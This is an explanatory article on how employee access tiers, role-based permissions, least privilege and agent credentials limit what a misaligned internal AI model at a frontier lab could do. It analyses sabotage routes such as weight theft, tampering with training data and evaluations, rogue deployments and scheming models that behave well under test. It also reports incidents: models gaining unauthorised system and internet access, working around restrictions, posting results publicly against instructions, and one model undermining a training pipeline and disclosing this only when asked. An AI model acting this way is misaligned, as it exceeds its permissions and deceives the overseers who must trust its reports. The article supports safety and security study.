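# How employee access tiers and permissions limit what a misaligned internal AI model could do

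## Internal AI models and the harm a misaligned one could do

Internal deployment means making an AI system available only within the company that developed it. This is routine at companies that build the most capable models. Their staff work with a new model for weeks or months before any customer does, and some models are never released. For example, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that in August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had an internal model called "Model 2" that it had no plan to release. The model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, then the top of Anthropic's range.

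Besides answering employees' questions, internal AI models write company code, run experiments and help build their own successors. This work requires access to many of the systems that human researchers use. Access control, a long-established part of computer security, determines who may use such a model and what the model may access while it works. Its tools include passwords and keys, job roles with fixed sets of permissions (role-based access control), isolated computing environments, and approval by a second person. Companies adopted these tools to guard against outsiders and careless or dishonest employees. A model that has access similar to an employee's, and might have goals of its own, is a newer kind of insider. It is still unclear how well these tools can contain such a model.

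### Agents, pipelines and misaligned models

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a code repository or a browser. Suppose a researcher asks one to find out why an experiment crashed overnight. The agent opens the log files, edits a script, runs it again, reads the new error message, and keeps going until the script works or the agent gives up. The researcher sees the result, but perhaps not much of what the agent did to get it.

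An automated pipeline is a software process that calls a model or starts agents without a person at each step. A company might run one that sends every proposed code change to a model for comment, or one that has a model grade another model's answers during training. Agents can also start other agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's present agents as able to run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The nearest person can therefore be several steps away from the program that acts.

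A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. This can happen without malice, because developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others rather than by writing its goals in code. Its goals may therefore end up close to what the developers intended but not the same. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests might aim to pass tests rather than to produce software that works.

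A misaligned model is scheming when it deliberately hides its goals while acting on them. If a model cheats on tests openly, people notice and can try to correct it. A scheming model would behave well whenever it expected to be watched, so a clean record would be weak evidence about its goals.

### Affordances and permissions

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, distinguishes between affordances and permissions. An affordance is something an AI system is technically able to reach or do, and a permission is an authorisation to use that affordance in a given way. For example, if an agent has to explain odd results in a database of experiments, its network connection to the database is an affordance, while reading the tables and changing them require separate permissions. An engineer who wants to be sure that the agent alters nothing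 can keep the connection and grant only permission to read, or remove the connection and give the agent a copy of the tables.

Stix and colleagues recommend that a company first ask whether a task needs a given affordance at all. If it does, the company should review every action the affordance makes possible and use permissions to allow only those the task requires, following the principle of least privilege. They also warn that a more advanced future model might manipulate a poorly informed user into granting it more access than it should have.

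Two reports from the summer of 2026 illustrate the difference between affordances and permissions. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases during cybersecurity tests, which the company runs with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The company explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a misconfigured test environment had left the models with internet access, an affordance they were not supposed to have. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had provided internet access on purpose, but the model used it for actions it did not have permission to take.

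Stix and colleagues concentrate on affordances and permissions rather than the model itself because researchers still understand little about which capabilities and inclinations would make a model dangerous. Access limits are appealing mainly because a company can set them without first determining the model's goals, which is especially important if the model might be hiding something.

### How internal use differs from public use

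The model that employees use may be quite different from the one the public uses, even if both have the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two by configuration, access and application.

A model's configuration is the set of safeguards and tools around it. Companies train public models to refuse harmful requests and put content filters around them. Inside the company, researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions designed to comply with any request. Internal models may also be allowed to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs, and connect to other internal AI systems, which no customer's chatbot can do.

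Customers access the model through a defined interface with limited permissions, and the company meters and logs what they do. Some employees can change the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request), the guidelines for the model's behaviour or the tools connected to it. They can also set up several models so that one decides which of the others to call, with little human oversight of the exchange.

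Customers mostly use a model separately from the developer's own systems, while employees can use it on detailed user data, company strategy or AI research itself. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Claude's "very active role in designing the next Claude".

Their comparison describes what internal deployment makes possible and does not survey what companies actually do. They illustrate it with public statements by company leaders, and they write that deep configuration access exists "in some cases". Still, the comparison exposes a gap in the usual justification for lighter safeguards, which is that the company controls the environment and knows its users. That justification reasonably addresses the risk of a stranger misusing the model, but not the risk that the model itself is misaligned, because an agent that can change training code can do so no matter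 who typed the request.

Kwon and Casper add that no single check, whether an input filter, an output review or a periodic audit, captures the combined risk from a system that can call other AI systems, modify the code they depend on and launch training runs. Outsiders are also badly placed to notice trouble because, unless the company chooses to speak, an internal model generates none of the user reports, independent research or press coverage that a public model does.

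### The scale of internal use in 2026

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (quoted in Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work that month, up from under 1% in February. Claude also wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, according to the company's November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

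OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares the hours that agents run with the hours that staff in the company's research organisation work. Before June 2026, agents ran for fewer total hours than staff worked. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. By November, the ratio had reached 5.7, a figure that Pistillo and colleagues take from OpenAI's follow-up post of the same title.

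An agent workday here is eight hours of running time. An agent may get more or less done in that time than a person would, so 5.7 does not mean that each researcher has gained the output of 5.7 colleagues. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and its figures cover most but not all agent use.

People are still part of the process. They intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. People at OpenAI also still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Pistillo and colleagues quote a figure that Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. They argue that the faster everything else runs, the more each remaining human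 step looks like a bottleneck, and the stronger a company's incentive to remove it. The idle time can also be read as reassuring, since it suggests that someone is still steering.

Access limits matter because employees now have little attention to give each agent they run. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of model time a day at customer prices, and a growing number were running four or more agents at once. Nobody can watch four agents closely while doing their own job, so for much of the working day, what an agent can do depends on the permissions someone set beforehand.

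### What a misaligned model could do with this access

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which are arguments about how much danger its models pose given their behaviour and the safeguards around them. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, defines sabotage risk as the risk of autonomous actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". It divides this risk into eight pathways, and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview uses a similar list. Six of the eight involve Anthropic's own research, code and computers. The other two concern other AI developers and major governments, where a model could distort research or decisions.

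The harms fall into six groups based on what the model would do, including tampering with evaluations, which is added from the account by Pistillo and colleagues. The access each harm requires depends on the act involved.

| Harm | What the model would do | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak work on safety research | Do consistently poor work on making AI safe, or spoil one important project | An ordinary research assignment. Poor work takes no permission beyond those that come with the job. |
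| Hidden flaws in code | Leave a weakness in company software that a later misaligned model could use | Permission to propose changes to a code repository, and a reviewer, human or automated, who accepts the change |
| Tampering with training data or evaluations | Alter what a future model learns from, or the tests that measure it | Permission to change datasets, the systems that score answers during training, or the code and results of evaluations |
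| Theft of weights | Copy a model out of the company | Permission to read the weights where the company stores or runs them, and a network route out that can carry very large files |
| Unapproved running of models | Start copies of itself or another model for purposes nobody approved | Permission to start jobs on the company's computers, and either the weights or a service that runs the model |
| Influence on decisions | Slant the advice, summaries or test results that people rely on | Readers who trust its work. It need not be able to change any system, though authority to approve things would make the harm more direct. |

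Pistillo and colleagues worry most about tampering, because its effects could outlast the model that did it. A misaligned agent that shaped the training of its successor could pass on its misalignment, and if it also tampered with the evaluations, the company might deploy the successor without knowing it was misaligned. The successor would be more capable and would then work on the model after it. They call this a "misalignment cycle". It remains hypothetical, and each round would require the agent's changes to survive everything that other people and systems do to the same training run. But companies already give agents the kind of access the cycle would start from, using them to generate and filter training data and to analyse evaluation results.

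METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a report in May 2026 on internal agents at leading developers. Pistillo and colleagues quote its judgement that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning model runs outside the developer's control. Keeping a large operation running on computers that other people also use and pay for would be much harder than starting a few unapproved processes.

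An AI agent's influence on a company's decisions depends on how much authority the company gives it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people still make the consequential choices, such as whether to deploy a model, so an agent influences those choices through what those people read. If agents came to approve experiments or deployments themselves, a misaligned one could, for instance, steer research towards kinds of model that are harder to monitor, without having to convince anyone.

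### Acute and diffuse sabotage

Acute sabotage is harm done through one or a few distinct acts. Copying the weights out of the company is the clearest example. Diffuse sabotage is harm that builds up from many acts that each look minor, such as consistently weak work on safety research. Some harms can take either form. For example, a model could make software easier to attack through a single flaw in a critical piece of it (acute) or through many slightly careless changes across the codebase (diffuse).

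An acute harmful act usually needs a particular permission, which a company can withhold or make subject to a person's approval, but a single failure of that control may be enough to let the harm happen. A single failure hardly matters with diffuse sabotage, but there may be no permission to withhold, because the agent does the damage with the same access that makes it useful. For example, an agent that deliberately picks a mediocre experiment over a good one breaks no rule, and people make the same choice by honest mistake every day.

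The problem is worse when thousands of agents run on the same model. They share whatever tendencies training gave it, so they could all do slightly poor safety work without communicating. This has no close parallel among human employees, since one person quietly slacking off doesn't make the rest do the same.

The harm a misaligned model could do also depends on its competence. Anthropic (2025) argued in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 that the evidence gave strong reassurance against harms that require long, highly reliable execution without detection, and less reassurance against others. To the extent that this reassurance rested on the model's limitations, it weakens as models become more capable. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing its own system as able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

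### Whether current models have such goals

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had no dangerous coherent misaligned goals and only limited, context-dependent misalignment. The finding appears in the *Sabotage Risk Report* and in the company's broader *Risk Report* (2026) of the same month. A coherent goal would push a model's actions in one direction across many situations, whereas context-dependent misalignment is bad behaviour that particular situations trigger.

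Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 rests on three claims. First, the model was unlikely to develop a dangerous hidden goal, given earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately producing subtly misaligned models. Second, the company's alignment tests found no such goal. Third, the model could not have undermined those tests, in part because it was unreliable on complex tasks.

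The other claims depend on that last one, and recent evidence has weakened it. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues also point to work that Anthropic researchers published in August 2026 on "Hacker-Opus", a model they had trained to be misaligned. Standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish models of this kind from the company's production models. Passing those tests is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than it looked in February, though this does not show that the production models are misaligned.

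In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that the company cited the summer's cybersecurity incidents as a reason. Anthropic attributes those incidents to poor operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither problem amounts to a hidden long-term plan.

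Companies also base such ratings on incomplete records. Anthropic found the first three incidents by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them. That incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic lacked relevant evidence when it assessed the model so favourably in February. The assessment could still be correct, since a model can break into a system in pursuit of an assigned task without any coherent goal of its own.

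The August rating has had little outside review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The rating also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November.

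More cases have come to light since August. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. OpenAI had a more disruptive incident in July, when it discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that its training runs depended on and restored it with significant additional restrictions.

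## Who may use an unreleased model, and when

The people training a new model are the first to use it. Developers save working copies during training, and the training team can give these copies problems to solve, or run them as agents, long before the model is finished. Safety testers, some or all of the technical staff, contractors who rate the model's answers, outside evaluators, and a few selected customers get access later, in an order that varies. Before giving any group access, the company can require a check and decide which safeguards to switch on.

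### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of the document.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What comes first | Main safeguards |
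|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers who train and test it in isolated environments | No earlier stage; the model may not have finished its safety training | No internet connection; monitoring of everything the model produces |
| Internal deployment | Employees in their daily work, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model, including replays of past coding sessions | The same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as in public products; monitoring; usually an automated review of risky actions by coding agents |
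| External deployment | Customers | Further safety tests, a look back at warnings from internal use and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders | Filters and monitoring, plus later investigation of suspicious accounts |

The move from research to internal deployment matters most for a misaligned model. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it isolates the model. Once employees use the model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Safety then depends much more on the model behaving well, and on monitoring to catch it if it doesn't. A scheming model would have more reason to pass the tests at this point than almost any others.

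OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) also reported. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a model at the "High" capability level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one at the higher "Critical" level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra, an upcoming model, came close to the Critical level for cyber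 capabilities.

A company can also take access back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring, and it took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not captured, such as posting results publicly after being told to share them only inside the company. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

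This is good evidence for starting with a small group, because the tests before internal use missed the problem and real use revealed it. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because in at least one case the model told the user it was working around a restriction, which a scheming model would avoid doing.

Reversals have also happened at the research stage. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it was tightening safeguards after the July incident in its research infrastructure, which also reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to TechSpot, OpenAI paused research work that let frontier models run code or use the internet. Some of this work had resumed under tighter controls by the time of the report, but much of the work involving Astra had not.

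### Mythos Preview's six weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic first gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after an alignment review that the model's *System Card* (2026) describes as successful. The company announced the model six weeks later, on April 7, and offered it only to a small set of outside customers.

The review was new. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes it as a 24-hour process focused on alignment, held before Anthropic used the model more widely as an internal agent. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unsigned summary of the system card, gives more detail. For those 24 hours, Anthropic kept the model out of internal agent tools such as Claude Code, its coding assistant. Staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick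 assessments in parallel. They tested whether the model would try to copy its own weights out, checked whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding agents.

A day is enough to catch a model that misbehaves often, but a dozen quick tests could easily miss rare misbehaviour. Replaying real requests is probably the most useful part against a model that behaves better under test, since those requests look like ordinary work. This matters because, according to the same summary, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings found that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, the model considered whether it was being tested.

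After the review, access widened quickly. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says that staff came to use the model broadly because it seemed so reliable and well aligned, "often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models. Giving a trustworthy model more freedom is sensible, but a scheming model could gain the same freedom by behaving well.

Employees also used versions of the model that behaved worse than the one customers received. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic recorded involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic considered the final version greatly improved, though not entirely free of reckless or deceptive behaviour.

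### Models that stay inside

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers two models that the public cannot use, whose status thezvi (2026) summarises in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely even among its own staff. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Axios reported that staff use both "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and evaluates without intending to release them.

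Model 2's lead depends on the measure. It scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, a small difference with wide error bars. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. So its clearest advantage is in research work, where a misaligned model could affect its successors.

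Yet Model 2 had not gone through Anthropic's full set of pre-deployment tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If a model gets its fullest testing when the company decides to release it, a model kept internal may do more sensitive work after less testing than a released one. Anthropic did assess Model 2's risks in the August report, but with less confidence than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in capability.

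This arrangement may become more common. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, describes a debate at both companies about reserving future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Restricting a model to internal use would remove the danger from malicious customers but not the danger to the company's own research.

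### The 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Amodei presents this as an experiment and a "first small step" towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

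The rule restricts what people may do with the model but not who may use it. It does not bar safety testing, and its wording also seems to allow work on Anthropic's products. Somebody therefore has to decide which work counts as capabilities research, which is not always obvious. An engineer who uses the new model to speed up a shared data-processing tool may be helping the next training run without thinking of it that way. The phrase "advances the frontier" also needs interpreting, because a model can be well ahead on research tasks but barely ahead on the general index, as Model 2 was.

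Two weeks gives testers much more time than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview to examine a new model before it can influence its successor's training. The benefit depends on how they use that time. They may well catch a model that misbehaves carelessly, but one that waits to misbehave could go undetected.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that the wait is far too short to slow the race towards self-improving AI. As an optimistic case, Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days. The objection is strong if the wait is meant to give society time to adapt, but weaker if the aim is only to test each model before it works on the next one.

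### Practice at other developers

The Future of Life Institute asked developers whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment (*Indicator Survey Responses*, July 2025). One developer answered that outside tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyberattack skills came before. Another answered that outside tests finished afterwards, so its staff were already using the model widely when the testers reported.

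METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the published policies of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all include capability thresholds (levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards) and measures to protect model weights. These commitments are relevant to internal use, but a policy can contain both without specifying which employees may use a new model, what check is required beforehand, or which filters are on. It is therefore hard to infer from the policies whether any of the four companies has an equivalent of OpenAI's stage review or Anthropic's 24-hour window.

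### Why some users get fewer safeguards

Some versions lack safeguards because they are unfinished. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) explains that models in development may not have completed safety and alignment training. Their users are mostly researchers, who need to see what the training has produced so far.

Testers of dangerous abilities need reduced safeguards for a different reason. If a model refuses to write an attack program, the tester still doesn't know whether it could have written one. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the models in the company's July incident were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could fully measure their cyber abilities. The reduced safeguards may or may not have contributed to the break-in, but the case shows that people can have good reason to restrict a model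 least when they are testing its most dangerous skills.

Some professionals outside the company have legitimate work that ordinary filters would block. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had additional safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards for Claude Mythos 5 and limited access to a small number of trusted partners. OpenAI also has vetted-access programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences.

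Most of these filters detect requests for help with a weapon or an attack, so they would miss a misaligned agent that quietly weakens a safety experiment. Monitoring and logging matter more against such an agent, and a version with reduced refusals can still have both.

### Outside evaluators, partners and the June 2026 directive

OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on scope, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.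 Anthropic committed to "employee-like access", and Amodei writes that it has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

Companies have good reasons to limit visiting evaluators' access, including protecting trade secrets and model weights. But agents at OpenAI can already reach internal messages and source code, and evaluators who can see less than the agent they are studying may struggle to establish what it did.

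In June 2026 the US government directly helped decide who could use new models. A directive blocked foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline days after unveiling them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). Two weeks later, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5 was still unavailable. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 approved customers.

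O'Brien describes the effect on customers but doesn't say whether Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. They may have, because US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the US as an export. If the directive did cover staff, it would have cut off some human users but would not have changed the goals of a model that the remaining staff continued to run.

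### Two failures among contractors

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, and train the models on these judgements. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms. The Next Web, drawing on the August risk report, puts the scale at roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges over eleven months. Outside vendors had vetted these workers, but Anthropic assessed that someone seeking help with a weapon could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

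A setting meant only for internal use caused the gap by turning off both the blocking and the logging. When Anthropic discovered this, it had a Claude model search all the messages people had sent. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but now thinks it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere.

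The second failure involved Mythos Preview. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained a key to its models and were using the models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the blocking filters for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or customer data, or broke into the company's core networks.

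Both cases concern people who might misuse a model, and neither involved a model with hidden goals, but they matter for misalignment because a company can only monitor the users it knows about. For eleven months, one of the largest groups of people talking to Anthropic's models left no record in the systems meant for review. If a model had behaved strangely with them, Anthropic would have had to rely on a worker reporting it or someone later reading the raw transcripts.

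### What more users change for a misaligned model

Each new user gives a misaligned model more opportunities to cause harm. Agents started by different employees may have different credentials, and the security team may use a model on different systems than the training team does. Mythos Preview, for example, was used across research, model training, security and deployment safeguards at Anthropic. With more users, more people also read the model's advice. Feedback workers usually have no access to the company's systems, but their judgements help to shape later models, so even a model that can only talk to them has some influence.

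Having more users also gives a company more chances to notice something odd. If a model misbehaves at random in one session out of 1,000, and users notice one case in 100, then with 1,000 sessions a day the company would hear of a case about once every 100 days. With 100,000 sessions a day, it would hear of about one a day. Anthropic used similar reasoning for Mythos Preview. It argued that its earlier models could not reliably hide coherent misaligned goals across so much use, so warning signs should have appeared if they had such goals. It also counted a period of pilot use by staff as evidence about Mythos Preview's own alignment.

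The arithmetic works only if the misbehaviour is random. A scheming model would choose when to misbehave, and a wider release gives it more opportunities, including sessions that nobody reads. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem, in which a model decides that it can't risk getting caught and so does nothing, or only things that would go unnoticed for many months. The company considered this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, because of their limited ability to act covertly.

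People also have to recognise a problem when they see it. thezvi thinks monitored pilot use is valuable but doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem, because break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests went unnoticed until events at OpenAI prompted a search of old records. OpenAI did find the problem with its long-running model early enough to pause access, while monitoring the limited group using it. That small group was more useful for detection than 50,000 feedback workers whose conversations weren't logged.

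How much a wider release helps also depends on the kind of harm. To steal weights, a model may need only one careless user with the right access, so every additional user with that access adds risk. If a model deliberately does weak safety research, any single user will find it hard to spot, but comparing records from hundreds of users might reveal the pattern, if the company keeps them.

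## Whose credentials an AI agent works under

An employee who is allowed to use an unreleased model can usually run it as an agent, which then needs permission to use the company's systems. A file store checks the credential sent with each request (a password, key or token) and allows whatever that credential's owner may do, whether a person or a model sent the request. Someone therefore has to decide whether the agent carries the employee's credential, a version of it with fewer permissions, or one issued to the agent itself.

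### Roles, sessions and least privilege

Large organisations usually assign permissions to job roles rather than to individuals, an approach called role-based access control. *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992), by Ferraiolo and Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposed the scheme. Many civilian systems at the time let whoever controlled a file decide who else could read it, which made little sense in a hospital or a bank because the records belong to the organisation. With roles, a hospital decides once what pharmacists may do, and each pharmacist gains those permissions on joining and loses them on leaving.

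Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues set out the scheme formally in *Role-Based Access Control Models* (1996). Their basic model has users, roles, permissions and sessions. The organisation assigns users to roles and permissions to roles. A session is one stretch of work in which a user switches on some or all of their roles, and its authority is the union of what those active roles allow:

authority(session) = permissions(role 1) ∪ permissions(role 2) ∪ … , for every role active in the session

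The permissions of all active roles are combined, so switching on another role can add permissions but never removes any. For simplicity, Sandhu and colleagues defined a user as a human being, but they noted that the definition could extend to autonomous agents such as robots.

Sessions let people work with less than their full authority, a principle that is older than roles. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They were thinking mostly of accidents. For example, a badly written program can't corrupt the payroll file if it doesn't have permission to write to it.

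### One researcher, three ways to run an agent

Suppose a researcher called Lena has three roles that together give her seven permissions. As a researcher, she can read experiment logs, edit experiment scripts and start small jobs on the cluster, the company's shared pool of computers. As an evaluator, she can read secret test questions and record models' scores. This week she is also the on-call engineer, so she can read the settings of shared services and stop anybody's job.

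One of Lena's experiments crashed overnight, and she asks an agent to find out why and fix it. To do this, the agent needs her three researcher permissions. It also needs to read the storage system's logs, which Lena isn't allowed to read.

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | Whose name the activity log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited credentials | All seven things Lena can do | Lena's |
| Overlap of user and task | Read experiment logs, edit scripts, start small jobs | Lena's, ideally with a note that an agent acted for her |
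| Own identity | Whatever the company gave the agent's account: say, read every team's experiment logs and the storage logs, and post a report | The agent's |

Inheriting the user's credentials is the easiest option to set up. The agent runs in Lena's terminal and can do whatever she can. That includes reading the secret test questions and stopping her colleagues' jobs, neither of which has anything to do with the crash. Worse, it can both change an experiment and record the score. Sandhu and colleagues addressed such conflicts with constraints, such as a rule that nobody may have the researcher and evaluator roles active at once. Lena could also start the agent in a session with only her researcher role switched on, but she would have to remember to do so every time, and busy people skip steps like that.

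With the overlap, the agent gets only the permissions that Lena has *and* the task needs. It has to ask about the storage logs, which is slower but lets a person decide. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes a commercial version in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. An administrator decides which systems the agent may connect to, and each user then authorises their own account. Administrators can also block individual actions, so that an agent may draft documents but not send them, or search records but not delete them.

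It is hard to tell which permissions a task needs. A request like "Fix my experiment" is vague, and a company that has to guess will probably grant too many permissions, because people complain when an agent stalls but not when it has permissions it doesn't use.

Even if an agent has only the permissions its job requires, it can still do that job dishonestly. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes an experiment set in an AI lab, in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline and let the run appear successful. It disclosed this only when someone asked directly. Several other models also made unauthorised changes, but disclosed them. An agent working on a training pipeline has to be able to edit it, so restricting its other permissions wouldn't have helped.

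Automated pipelines usually have their own identity because they run without a user whose credentials they could use. Clinton calls this a system service account and gives a ticket-sorting agent and an autonomous code reviewer as examples. Each has one purpose and only the permissions that purpose requires. The activity log is also much easier to read, because the agent's actions don't appear under a person's name. But the account isn't limited by Lena's permissions, so in the example it can read storage logs that she can't.

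According to Clinton, everything Anthropic deploys uses either a service account with no human identity attached or a human credential with an accountable person at the keyboard. Accountability becomes ambiguous between these two cases, when an agent uses someone's delegated identity in systems that person isn't watching. The division seems less clear in practice, because a researcher who starts four agents under their own name and then goes to a meeting has put all four in this middle category without changing any permissions.

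### The confused deputy

A program with its own identity can end up using its authority for a user who lacks that authority. Hardy (1988) described the classic case in *The Confused Deputy*. A company's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could ask the compiler to save debugging output to a file of their choice, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

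Every step passed the computer's permission checks. The compiler had both its own authority and the user's, with no way to specify which it was using for a given request. Hardy proposed that the user instead pass the compiler a capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants authority to use it. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to pass.

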